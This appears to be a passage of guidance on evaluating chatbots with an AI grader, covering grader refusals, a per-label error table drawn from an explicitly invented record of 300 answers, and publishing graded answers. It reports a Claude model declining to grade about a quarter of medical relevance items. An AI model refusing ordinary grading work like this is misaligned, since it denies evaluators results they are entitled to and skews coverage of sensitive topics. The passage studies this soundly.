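Answers left without a grade because the grader refused should be counted separately from those where its reply was unreadable. In JudgeSense, one Claude model declined to judge about a quarter of the relevance items, which came from medical research, while most of the other graders declined none. Leaving out refused answers without saying so can remove most of a sensitive topic from the results.

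Errors by label need their own table. This one covers the 300 test answers in the invented record.

| Human label | Grader: Correct | Grader: Partially Correct | Grader: Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 171 | 8 | 1 | 180 |
| Partially Correct | 9 | 48 | 3 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 6 | 52 | 60 |

The grader agrees with people on 271 of the 300 answers (90%), but on only 80% of the 60 that people labelled Partially Correct. It marks 9 of those 60 Correct, which is the kind of error its known failure with vague causes would produce. A chatbot that often gives vague causes would therefore score too high, and readers could see why from this table.

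Where licences and privacy allow, the developer should also publish the graded answers and the verdicts. If the provider later retires the model, others can still grade the same answers with a new one and compare the results.
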